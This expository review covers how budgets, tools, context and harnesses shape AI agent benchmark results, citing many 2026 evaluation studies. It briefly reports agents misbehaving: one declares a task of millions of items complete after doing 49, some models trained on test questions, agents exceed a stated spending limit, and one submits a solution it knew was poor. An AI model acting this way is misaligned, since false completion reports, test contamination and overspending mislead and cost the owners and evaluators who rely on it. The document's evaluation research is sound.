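Cached input is repeated text for which the provider reuses stored computation. Suppose the failing-test agent writes 150 tokens per turn. Over 30 turns, it reads 495,000 tokens, of which 31,000 are new and 464,000 are cached, and writes 4,500. If new input has a weight of 1, cached input 0.1 and output 2, the weighted total is 31,000 + 46,400 + 9,000 = 86,400.

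| What the cap counts | Total after 30 turns | Turns possible with a cap of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 499,500 | 30 |
| Weighted total | 86,400 | 87 |
| Output only | 4,500 | About 200, when the context window is full |

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) ran agents on their own hardware and examined the token records of 693 runs in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*. Input made up 99% of the tokens, and 94.9% of that input came from the cache, so the device had to compute only 6% of the total. An energy estimate based on the full count would be about 17 times too high.

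A budget of "5 million tokens" therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how to count them. Sonthalia and colleagues' agents had 5 million weighted tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts all input, output and reasoning tokens, so 5 million would usually allow a much shorter run.

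Whether an agent finishes within a time cap depends partly on the speed of the hardware. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, building a simulation of a power converter took the agent 80 minutes with an open-weight model on a small local device and three minutes with a cloud model. The cloud model generated tokens 2.5 times as fast and needed only 6,200 of them, compared with 102,300 for the local model. With a one-hour cap, the local agent would have failed for both reasons.

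A money cap accounts for price differences between models, which a token cap ignores. With the same cap of 5 million weighted tokens, the average run in Sonthalia and colleagues' study cost $0.22 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $29.02 with Claude Opus 5. Agents can also spend money on things other than tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents that investigate cyberattacks and added the price of outside services to the cost of the model. A web search cost half a cent, while buying the ownership history of an internet domain cost $1.29. Their totals leave out servers and human analysts' time, so they understate what an investigation would cost a company.

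### Drawing a capability curve from finished runs

A capability curve shows how an agent's success rate changes with its budget. METR (2026) similarly describes ability as a curve of score against expenditure, which can be money, time or tokens. METR usually draws agents' curves as flattening faster than people's, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. If so, extra spending at high budgets helps an agent less than it helps a person.

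An evaluator can plot the whole curve of score against budget from one set of runs by giving the agent a high cap, recording when each run succeeds, and then applying lower caps to the records. McFadyen and colleagues write *s* for a run's final score and *κ* for the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. At a budget of *t* tokens, the run scores *s* if *κ* ≤ *t* and zero otherwise. The curve shows the average over all runs.

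Suppose the agent with the price library makes five attempts with a cap of 500,000 tokens. Four succeed, after 60,000, 140,000, 210,000 and 380,000 tokens, and one fails. The success rate is 20% at 100,000 tokens, 60% at 250,000 and 80% at 500,000. The rate above 500,000 is unknown, because the failed run might have succeeded with slightly more tokens.

This method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a lower cap. That is reasonable for agents that don't know their budget, and Kassianik and colleagues did not tell their agents about the cost cap. An agent that knew it had only 100,000 tokens might skip an expensive search and try the most likely repair first. A curve drawn afterwards could then understate what the agent can do with a small budget.

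The scoring rule can also make a curve look better than the agent's work. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted the best one. Such a curve can never fall, even if the agent finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with rubrics written by physicians. Success rates didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct repairs.

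In half of the runs, the harness also told the agent whether each submission was correct. An owner who leaves an agent alone can give this feedback only if they already have a way to check the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The curve without feedback is therefore better evidence of unaided capability. The difference should be smaller for a task like repairing the price library, since the agent can run the tests itself.

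### How much larger budgets raise scores

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

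Gains of this kind soon require very large token budgets. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points each time the budget doubles. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would require a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found similar growth in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later tested five models on the same attack and found that two did level off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably gone as far as it could, and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing a large share of the steps.

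In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million also improved performance outside cyber tasks, by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues' technical paper reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points on the same benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the smaller gains start from the highest budgets that published tests commonly use, which are already well above 1 million tokens.

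The table gives these gains for all five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Common budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
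| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that increasing budgets beyond the usual level does little to improve scores on either software benchmark. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for Terminal-Bench, where the budget grew by only 37% and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The gain per doubling on Terminal-Bench was also close to that on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

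Scores on HealthBench barely rose with a budget 625 times as large. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits HealthBench, where the agent gave medical advice with no tools and nothing to test it against. But the ability to check answers cannot be the whole explanation, because agents gained 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, also without tools or feedback.

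### How the cap changes time horizons

Budgets also affect time horizons, since an agent is more likely to run out of tokens on a long task than on a short one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knows that this low cap understates what the best models can do, but uses it to compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models also succeed too often for AISI to estimate where they start to fail.

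When AISI later raised the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger cap. AISI had estimated, over a longer period, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. If that rate also held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months.

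The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long people need for them. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six even with the low cap, and always solved the sixth without that cap. Adding a few harder tasks could considerably change the estimated horizon and therefore the slope of the trend.

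These results also cover only models released by April 2026. AISI's December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, covers much stronger models. If newer models continue to make better use of large budgets, tests capped at 2.5 million tokens will understate their abilities even more.

### How many tokens a longer task needs

An evaluator who wants to test longer tasks needs to know how much to raise the cap. Suppose the number of tokens grows as the human working time raised to the power *k*. If *k* is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if *k* is 2, it needs four times as many. When the cap rises by a factor *B* and the horizon rises by a factor *H*, the implied exponent is

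*k = log B / log H*.

For the best models, the cap rose by a factor of 20 and the horizon by a factor of 7, so the exponent *k* is about 1.5. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. If each step means a thousandfold increase, the rule implies an even higher exponent.

| Comparison | Increase in human time | Increase in tokens | Implied exponent |
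|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2 to 14 hours | 7 times | 20 times | 1.5 |
| One recent model, 40 minutes to 4 hours | 6 times | 20 times | 1.7 |
| Rule of thumb, a minute to an hour | 60 times | 1,000 times | 1.7 |
| Rule of thumb, an hour to a 40-hour week | 40 times | 1,000 times | 1.9 |

Yet AISI reports a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A budget 20 times as large would have raised the horizon from 2 hours to 40 hours with an exponent of 1, and to about 144 hours with an exponent of 0.7.

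The horizons may be consistent with the fit, because the two measure different things. AISI fitted the exponent to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, by any model. An 80% horizon requires one model to succeed reliably, and a model can fail a long task for many reasons besides a lack of tokens. Extra tokens should therefore raise the horizon by less than the fit suggests. The fitted exponent may also be too low, because a token cap excludes the successes that would have used the most tokens, and these are probably more common on long tasks.

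The rule of thumb is harder to reconcile with the exponent, since both describe how many tokens a task needs. Even if a one-minute task needed 99,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 would put a 40-hour week at about 240 million, well short of billions. The exponent may instead describe how human time grows with tokens, in which case the equivalent exponent in the table would be between 1.0 and 1.4, much closer to the other values. This is only a guess, because AISI writes that tokens grow with human time. McFadyen and colleagues' paper concerns the benchmark curves, and AISI described the work behind the exponent and the rule as forthcoming. Until AISI shows how it made the fit, neither the exponent nor the rule is a safe basis for choosing a budget.

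Resending the context every turn gives some reason to expect an exponent above 1 on short tasks. If a task twice as long takes twice as many turns, and the harness never compacts the context, the total number of tokens nearly quadruples. Once the harness starts compacting, each turn uses about the same number of tokens on average, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. A single exponent may therefore not fit both short and long tasks well.

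The disagreement affects how large a token budget long tasks need. If 50 million tokens are enough for a 14-hour task, a 40-hour task would need about 140 million if token use scales with task length to the power of 1, and about 250 million if the exponent is 1.5.

### Where more spending brings little

More spending helps with some kinds of work much more than others. Kassianik and colleagues tested agents on hacking challenges and on investigations of recorded attacks. On the challenges, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the agent made about 500 more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues say the results differ because an investigator gains more from choosing the right searches than from doing more of them.

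Two other differences may have contributed. The investigation test started from a higher cap, at which the agent may already have made most of its gains. Its data are also public, and some models could answer many of the questions without tools, which leaves less for a larger budget to improve.

*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten agents on a wider mix of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks, with a large pool of tools to choose from. It found little practical benefit from longer runs or from several separate attempts. AISI's results come mostly from agents with a few tools suited to the task, so they may not apply to an agent that also has to work out which tools it needs.

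How much a model reasons before each action can also matter, depending on the model. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) measured the share of everyday office and service tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased this share by 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by at most 3.7 points for GPT-5.4.

Extra reasoning can even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two small open-weight models on competition mathematics with up to 16,000 tokens per problem. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models had no tools, so these results don't show where accuracy would peak for an agent. A test that credits the best answer at any point in a run could not detect such a decline.

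MIRI (a research institute concerned with AI risk) also describes diminishing returns and eventual plateaus in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using scores from many models and benchmarks. AISI's finding of equal gains per doubling implies diminishing returns for each extra token. The two findings differ only on whether gains eventually level off, which seems to depend on the task and model.

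A larger cap makes no difference to an agent that stops early. In Sonthalia and colleagues' study, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to classify millions of products. It opened the input file and saw the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent ignored the warning, classified 49 products and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

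A token cap that is too small can waste money. AISI and Irregular recommend calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the cap stops nearly every run, falls as a higher cap lets more runs succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. In Li and colleagues' construction tasks, a local model called Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens and 32 of 62 with a cap of 230,000. The number of output tokens used per success fell from 5.4 million to 400,000. A cloud model passed all 12 of its runs on three of these tasks with the lower cap, using at most 49% of it, so a higher cap could not have helped.

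### Knowing how much is left

A model has no count of the tokens it has used unless the harness provides one. Even then, it has to work out how many more turns the remaining tokens allow. After 28 turns, the agent with the price library has about 62,000 tokens left. Each call now resends some 30,000 tokens, so that is enough for only two more turns, even though the agent writes just 150 tokens per turn. It would do better to submit its best repair than to start a new one.

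Sonthalia and colleagues tested this kind of judgement with jobs too large to do one item at a time. In one, the agent had to decide how well each of 2.6 million products matched a shopper's search. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every product would have cost about $17,000. The agent had to find a cheaper method, such as writing a program or training a small model, and apply it to the whole file within ten hours and 5 million weighted tokens. It could check its remaining budget at any time and was told that the harness would stop the run at the limit.

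Each of ten models did three such jobs twice. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs at the token cap, and eight of these had not produced the required output. Four of the eight used GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, the agent mentioned monitoring the budget in its reasoning, then launched a script that sent thousands of requests to the model and soon used up the remaining tokens. The agent had the budget information and apparently intended to use it, but it didn't estimate how many tokens the script would use.

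The researchers then repeated the 21 runs with the cap still in the instructions but no longer enforced. In one job, the agent had to recognize AI-written text, and its score was the chance that it would rate a random AI-written document as more suspicious than a random human one. Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929, which was better than asking the model about each document separately. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly doubled its score on another job, extracting facts from product listings. Yet 47 of the 60 results, compared with 48 before, were still clearly below what the same model achieved by answering items one at a time. Poor budgeting explains some of the worst results but not the general weakness. The individual improvements are uncertain, because each average covers only two runs and a repeated run can do better by chance.

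Li and colleagues separated the effect of the stated cap from that of the enforced cap. On two construction tasks, a larger local model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed one of eight runs when both caps were 115,000 output tokens. When the instructions still gave 115,000 but the harness allowed 230,000, it passed all four runs. The agent evidently needed the extra tokens and used them despite the lower figure in its instructions. With only four runs, this is good evidence that the enforced cap matters but weak evidence that the stated cap doesn't.

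In a further test, the harness added the number of tokens used and remaining to every tool result:

| Outcome | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 14 of 24 | 12 of 16 |
| Runs stopped at the cap | 10 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Runs stopped at the cap with a correct model already saved | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 |

The increase in passes could easily be due to chance. The notice mainly helped the agent recognize when to finish, and it reduced the energy used per solved task by about 40%. Sonthalia and colleagues' agents could look up the same information but had to remember to do so, which may be one reason so many hit the cap. The two studies used different models and tasks, so a direct comparison would require testing the same agents with the notice and with the lookup.

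Budget awareness therefore depends on both the harness and the model. The harness can report what is left, but the model has to predict how much of the budget its next step will use, reserve enough to deliver a result, and recognize when further work is unlikely to help.

### Whether a larger budget gives an agent more autonomy

An agent with 50 million tokens is more autonomous than one with 2.5 million in the sense that it can work for longer before a person has to step in. A larger budget can also increase what an agent can do without help, as AISI's cyber results show.

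But extra tokens don't let the agent make new kinds of decisions. If the evaluator raises the budget for the price library from 500,000 tokens to 5 million, the agent can try more repairs, but it still can't edit the tests, choose another task or contact the library's users. An agent that needs approval for every command would still need it, and would have to ask more often.

An agent may also fail to use its freedom to make decisions, however many tokens it gets. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a benchmark. The agents could choose the training method, the data and the order of the stages. They usually settled on a strategy before the first experiment, and changed it between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). They spent most of the budget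 adjusting details such as the learning rate.

Large increases in token use can add little accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, an agent that had extra guidance and used many more tokens made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its tokens, and the last 11 million or so added only 2.1 points. On competition mathematics, about 14 million additional tokens produced one more correct answer, which could have been luck.

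Lim and colleagues also continued the same unfinished runs with and without a person telling the agent once to switch strategy. With the same remaining budget, the instruction improved results on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. The agent had been allowed to switch all along and was able to carry out the new strategy, but it had not decided to switch on its own. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the newer models that the researchers tried gave more variable results or trained on the test questions. Newer models might change strategy more readily.

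Money is a partial exception because an agent can sometimes use it to get things that tokens cannot provide. If an agent may rent computers, buy data or pay people, a larger money budget expands its action space. For example, it could hire someone to investigate how European customers write prices. The permission to make such purchases gives the agent this new decision, and the size of the budget determines how much it can buy.

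### Letting the agent decide what to spend

An owner can also let the agent decide how to spend its budget. This increases granted autonomy by an amount that depends on whether the agent may only divide up a fixed budget, may also choose when to stop, or may raise its own cap.

Sonthalia and colleagues let their agents make the first two decisions, and many chose badly. For comparison, they wrote a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to have a model label examples, then trained two small models on the labels. In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent did worse than the better of these two small models. Opus 5 did much better on some jobs. For example, when extracting facts from product listings, it kept over 95% of the accuracy of asking the model about each item, at about 1/889 of the cost. A good model can therefore benefit from choosing its own method, but that freedom alone does not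 make its choices better than a simple plan made in advance.

To decide when to stop, an agent needs to compare the value of a success with the cost of improving its chances. Suppose an owner would pay $50 for a solved task, and each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 percentage points to the chance of success, as in AISI's illustration. Each doubling is then worth $2.70. Going from $2 to $4 is worthwhile because it costs only another $2, but going from $4 to $8 costs another $4, which is more than the improvement is worth. In practice, the agent would have to estimate how much its chances would improve on the particular task, and an overconfident agent would keep spending on a repair that will never work.

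A cap does not limit an agent's spending if the agent can keep raising it. The owner could instead let the agent spend freely up to a fixed amount, then require it to ask for more and explain what it has tried and what it expects the extra money to achieve. The harness would have to enforce the limit, because the agents in Sonthalia and colleagues' reruns exceeded the one stated in their instructions. The harness could also limit how much a single command may spend, so that a script like GPT-5.6 Sol's could not use up the remaining budget before the agent had saved any results.

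## How tools, context and budget interact in one test

Every model call resends the tool definitions and the history, so an agent with a larger tool catalog or a longer history gets fewer turns from the same token budget. Changing one of these settings therefore also changes how much the others matter.

### The same cap with different tool catalogs

Suppose an agent has a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the amount AISI allows when it compares models' time horizons. The prompt takes up 2,000 tokens, the history grows by 2,000 per turn, and the tool definitions take up *T* tokens. Counting only input, *N* turns use

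*N × T + 1,000 × N(N + 1)*

tokens. With 1,000 tokens of definitions, the agent completes 49 turns and cannot afford a 50th. With 55,000 tokens of definitions, it completes 29.

Both sizes are realistic. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the system prompt and tool definitions of three coding harnesses and found 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, cite an Anthropic example in which the definitions of 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens.

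Caching and compaction both give the agent more turns, but by very different amounts. In the table, cached input counts either in full or at a tenth. With compaction, whenever the history reaches 20,000 tokens, the harness makes one extra call and replaces the history with 4,000 tokens containing the prompt and a summary.

| Conditions | Turns with 1,000 tokens of definitions | Turns with 55,000 tokens of definitions |
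|---|---|---|
| No discount, no compaction | 49 | 29 |
| Cached input counts a tenth, 200,000-token window | 99 | 72 |
| Cached input counts a tenth, million-token window | 148 | 123 |
| Compaction, no discount | 173 | 33 |
| Compaction, cached input counts a tenth | 673 | 251 |

Compaction more than triples the number of turns with the small catalog but adds only four turns with the large one. The agent with the large catalog spends most of its budget rereading tool definitions, and compaction shortens only the history. That agent gains much more from the discount on cached input.

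The discount also changes which limit the agent reaches first. Without it, the agent with the small catalog runs out of budget when its working context is 99,000 tokens, so increasing the window from 200,000 to a million tokens would make no difference. With the discount, the agent fills the 200,000-token window while it still has budget left, and the larger window adds about 50 turns. An experiment on window size could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on how the evaluator counts cached tokens.

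The price of cached tokens varies by vendor and isn't always a tenth of the full input price. Liu and Han report that the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for them, and the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%. Under a money cap, the number of turns would also depend on this discount.

A specialized tool might do in one turn what would otherwise take five, and compaction can make an agent repeat work, but the arithmetic counts all turns as equally useful.

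### Three settings varied on the same tasks

In *EarthVerse*, Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) varied tools, context and budget on one set of tasks in which agents investigate real disasters. Each agent gets a question and a folder of reports, measurements and maps, typically about 34 files, and has to work out which records to use. In one task, about the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, the agent must distinguish an hourly temperature record from a coarser one and then calculate heat and humidity over the same period.

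The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of a score for the answer and a score for the research process. A language model assigns both by comparing the run with an expert's solution. All the runs below used GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning.

| Setting | Condition | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 general tools | 64.98 | 230,000 |
| | 20 tools | 59.98 | 233,000 |
| | 100 tools | 63.54 | 279,000 |
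| | All 170 tools | 55.18 | 273,000 |
| | 20 tools selected for each task | 66.39 | 180,000 |
| History | Aggressive compression | 50.19 | 197,000 |
| | Short recent history kept | 56.34 | 210,000 |
| | Long recent history kept | 63.85 | 228,000 |
| | Full history kept | 58.58 | 188,000 |
| Turn limit | 12 turns | 47.17 | 106,000 |
| | 24 turns | 53.49 | 161,000 |
| | 96 turns | 59.92 | 183,000 |
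| | Time limit only | 63.57 | 221,000 |

The agent with all 170 tools scored 9.80 points lower than the agent with six and used 19% more tokens. The six tools already let the agent find, read and search files, inspect tables, run Python and submit an answer. Cui and colleagues think the additional tools lowered the score because they offered similar analyses with different assumptions, and the agent combined the results as if they were comparable. However, the agent with 100 tools did almost as well as the one with six, so scores did not fall steadily as tools were added.

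The agent with the full catalog also made fewer tool calls, 13.9 per task against 15.8, so it used about 35% more tokens per call. The extra tokens did not reduce the number of turns it could take, because *EarthVerse* limits turns and time but not tokens. Under a token cap like the one in the worked example, the large catalog would probably have hurt performance more.

Keeping a long but limited part of the history worked better than keeping all of it, and much better than compressing it aggressively. Cui and colleagues found that with full histories, the agent reused rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers in later calculations. With aggressive compression, it made nearly twice as many tool calls as with a long history, and listed the files in its folder 5.4 times per task instead of 1.2. Much of this extra activity went into recovering what the harness had deleted.

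Compression didn't save tokens here. The agent with the full history used the fewest tokens of the four, and 81,000 of them came from the cache, compared with 11,000 under aggressive compression. If a cached token counts as a tenth of an uncached one, the full history used the equivalent of about 115,000 uncached tokens per task, and aggressive compression about 187,000. The worked example assumes that compaction doesn't change the number of necessary turns, which was far from true for this agent.

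A limit of 12 turns was clearly too low. Without a turn limit, the agent averaged about 15 tool calls, so many runs would have needed more than 12 turns. With a 96-turn limit, the agent scored 3.65 points lower than with no limit, but most of that gap is probably chance. It averaged fewer than 14 calls, so few runs can have come near the limit.

Chance may also have affected the result for tools. The reported averages are multiples of 0.05, which suggests the set had only 20 tasks. If so, one run falling from a perfect score to zero would lower the average by five points. With all 170 tools, the score on tasks that combine many sources fell from 97.5 to 47.5, which is what would happen if there were two such tasks and one failed completely. Cui and colleagues describe these comparisons as diagnostic and say that small differences need replication.

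They also changed one setting at a time. This shows that each setting can matter on the same tasks, but not how much the effect of one depends on another. To measure that, an evaluator would have to combine the settings, for example by testing every combination of six or 170 tools, a short or long history, and a low or high token cap. Each of these eight conditions would need enough tasks and repeated runs to separate the effects from chance.

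### Simple and commercial harnesses compared

A commercial harness changes many settings at once. Claude Code and Codex have longer prompts than a typical research harness and encourage to-do lists, and their developers optimize them for their own models. In February 2026, METR tested whether using simpler harnesses had led it to understate agents' time horizons.

METR's ReAct harness runs a plain loop of acting and observing. Its other harness, Triframe, calls the model before each action, once for advice, several times to propose actions and several times to rate them. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5, then resampled the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the results lean towards Triframe, but the difference is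 not statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens in both harnesses. In Claude Code, its score was still rising near the cap, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The estimated time horizon barely changed. AISI found much larger gains from bigger budgets, but it started from 2.5 million tokens and tested other models on cyber tasks.

The lack of a human user may have put the commercial harnesses at a disadvantage. METR points out that people mostly use these harnesses interactively and check on the work as it proceeds. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report to a nonexistent user, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, realized that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway, when a user might have told it to try something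 else.

The comparison also slightly favored METR's harnesses. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial harness with the better of its own two for that model. The result is good evidence that METR's standard measurements did not miss a large improvement for these two models, but weaker evidence that harnesses don't matter, since the results for GPT-5 in ReAct and Opus 4.5 in Triframe might have been quite different.

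### Studies that found large harness effects

Other comparisons from 2026 report much larger differences. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three harnesses on questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a harness with separate planning, acting and rating roles. These figures exclude runs that hit a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap between the best and worst harness falls from 28 points to 14. The simple loop had a browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The third harness had the same tools as the one with separate roles, and Opus improved on its simple-loop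 score by about as much there, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Right Fit* that the ranking of models can depend on the harness. They tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

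Liu and Han's results are closer to METR's. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard software tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

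### What could reconcile them

Some published differences are probably due to chance. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude led in OpenHands by only five tasks out of 63, so a second run could plausibly reverse the result. Claude's drop from 36 tasks to 19 is much harder to explain by chance, because variation between runs goes in both directions and mostly cancels out.

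Many of the larger differences come from specific faults. Li and colleagues found that 34 runs in PI hung on a final command that never returned, because PI's shell has no default time limit. Models that set their own time limits lose little from this. OpenHands stopped 55 runs after the same action failed several times in a row. In 48 of these, Kimi K3 repeated an edit command without a required input, an error that has little effect on the results of models that format their calls correctly.

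Liu and Han found a similar fault. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set of tasks. It does not continue a response after the output limit cuts it off, and 34 of its runs ended that way. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Averaging over models hides such cases, and reporting only the largest gap makes them look typical. Differences between benchmarks can also cancel out. In *When Agents Fail*, Kimi running in Codex scored below the baseline on one software benchmark and above it on another.

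A harness can also score badly because the evaluator connected it badly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs to the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the context window and time limit the same for all harnesses but lets each use its own tool formats, output limits, and retry and stopping rules. Under that definition, OpenCode's handling of cut-off responses counts as a harness effect. An evaluator who gave every harness the same generous output limit would remove part of that effect and report a smaller difference between harnesses.

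Estimates of how much the model and the harness each matter also depend on which runs are included. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability on SWE-bench Verified comes from the model, the harness and the particular pairing. Across all 166 runs on the public leaderboard, the model accounted for 53%, the harness for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the effects of model and harness are nearly impossible to separate. Among the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the model accounted for 81%, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%.

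The harness's 14% share can correspond to a large difference in success rates. Bulut measures ability in log-odds, the scale used for time horizons. In the overlapping runs, the harness's variance was 0.85, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.92. If an agent solves a task half the time with an average harness, a harness one standard deviation better would raise its success rate to about 72%. The harness's share is small mainly because the models differed much more. The 14% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

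Studies also differ in how they combine repeated runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on 36 long research tasks in three harness settings. When only the best of three attempts counted, changing the harness moved a model's score by at most 0.035. The average of the three attempts was more sensitive. Kimi K2.7 Code's average rose by 0.055 when the model switched from Claude Code to its developer's harness.

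The evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but the correlation nearly disappeared for the share of tasks with full credit. Starace found that, on hard questions, the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more elaborate harnesses.

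The budget probably also explains some of the disagreement. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times, although success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. A wasteful harness costs more to run but can still finish under a generous token cap, whereas a tight cap stops its runs early and lowers its score.

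It is hard to predict which harness will be wasteful. Of the three harnesses Liu and Han tested, mini-SWE-agent has by far the shortest prompt, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it used the most tokens and took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code took about as many steps as each other, but Claude Code cost roughly twice as much.

Together, the studies suggest that switching between working harnesses usually changes success rates by only a few points if the tools are equivalent and the budget is ample. METR's comparison largely met those conditions. A harness can have a much larger effect if it ends runs early, lacks a useful tool or wastes a limited budget. Evaluators can find these effects only by testing the specific model in the specific harness.

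### Stating what a success rate belongs to

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, use a notation that makes these conditions explicit. They write an agent's expected success rate as

*A(M, π ; D, I, E, H, B)*.

*M* is the model and *π* is the protocol for using it, such as making one attempt or choosing among several. *D* is the distribution of tasks, *I* the information the agent can see, *E* the environment, *H* the harness and *B* the budget. A measured success rate estimates *A* for that whole configuration, and Yang and colleagues explicitly reject treating it as a property of the model.

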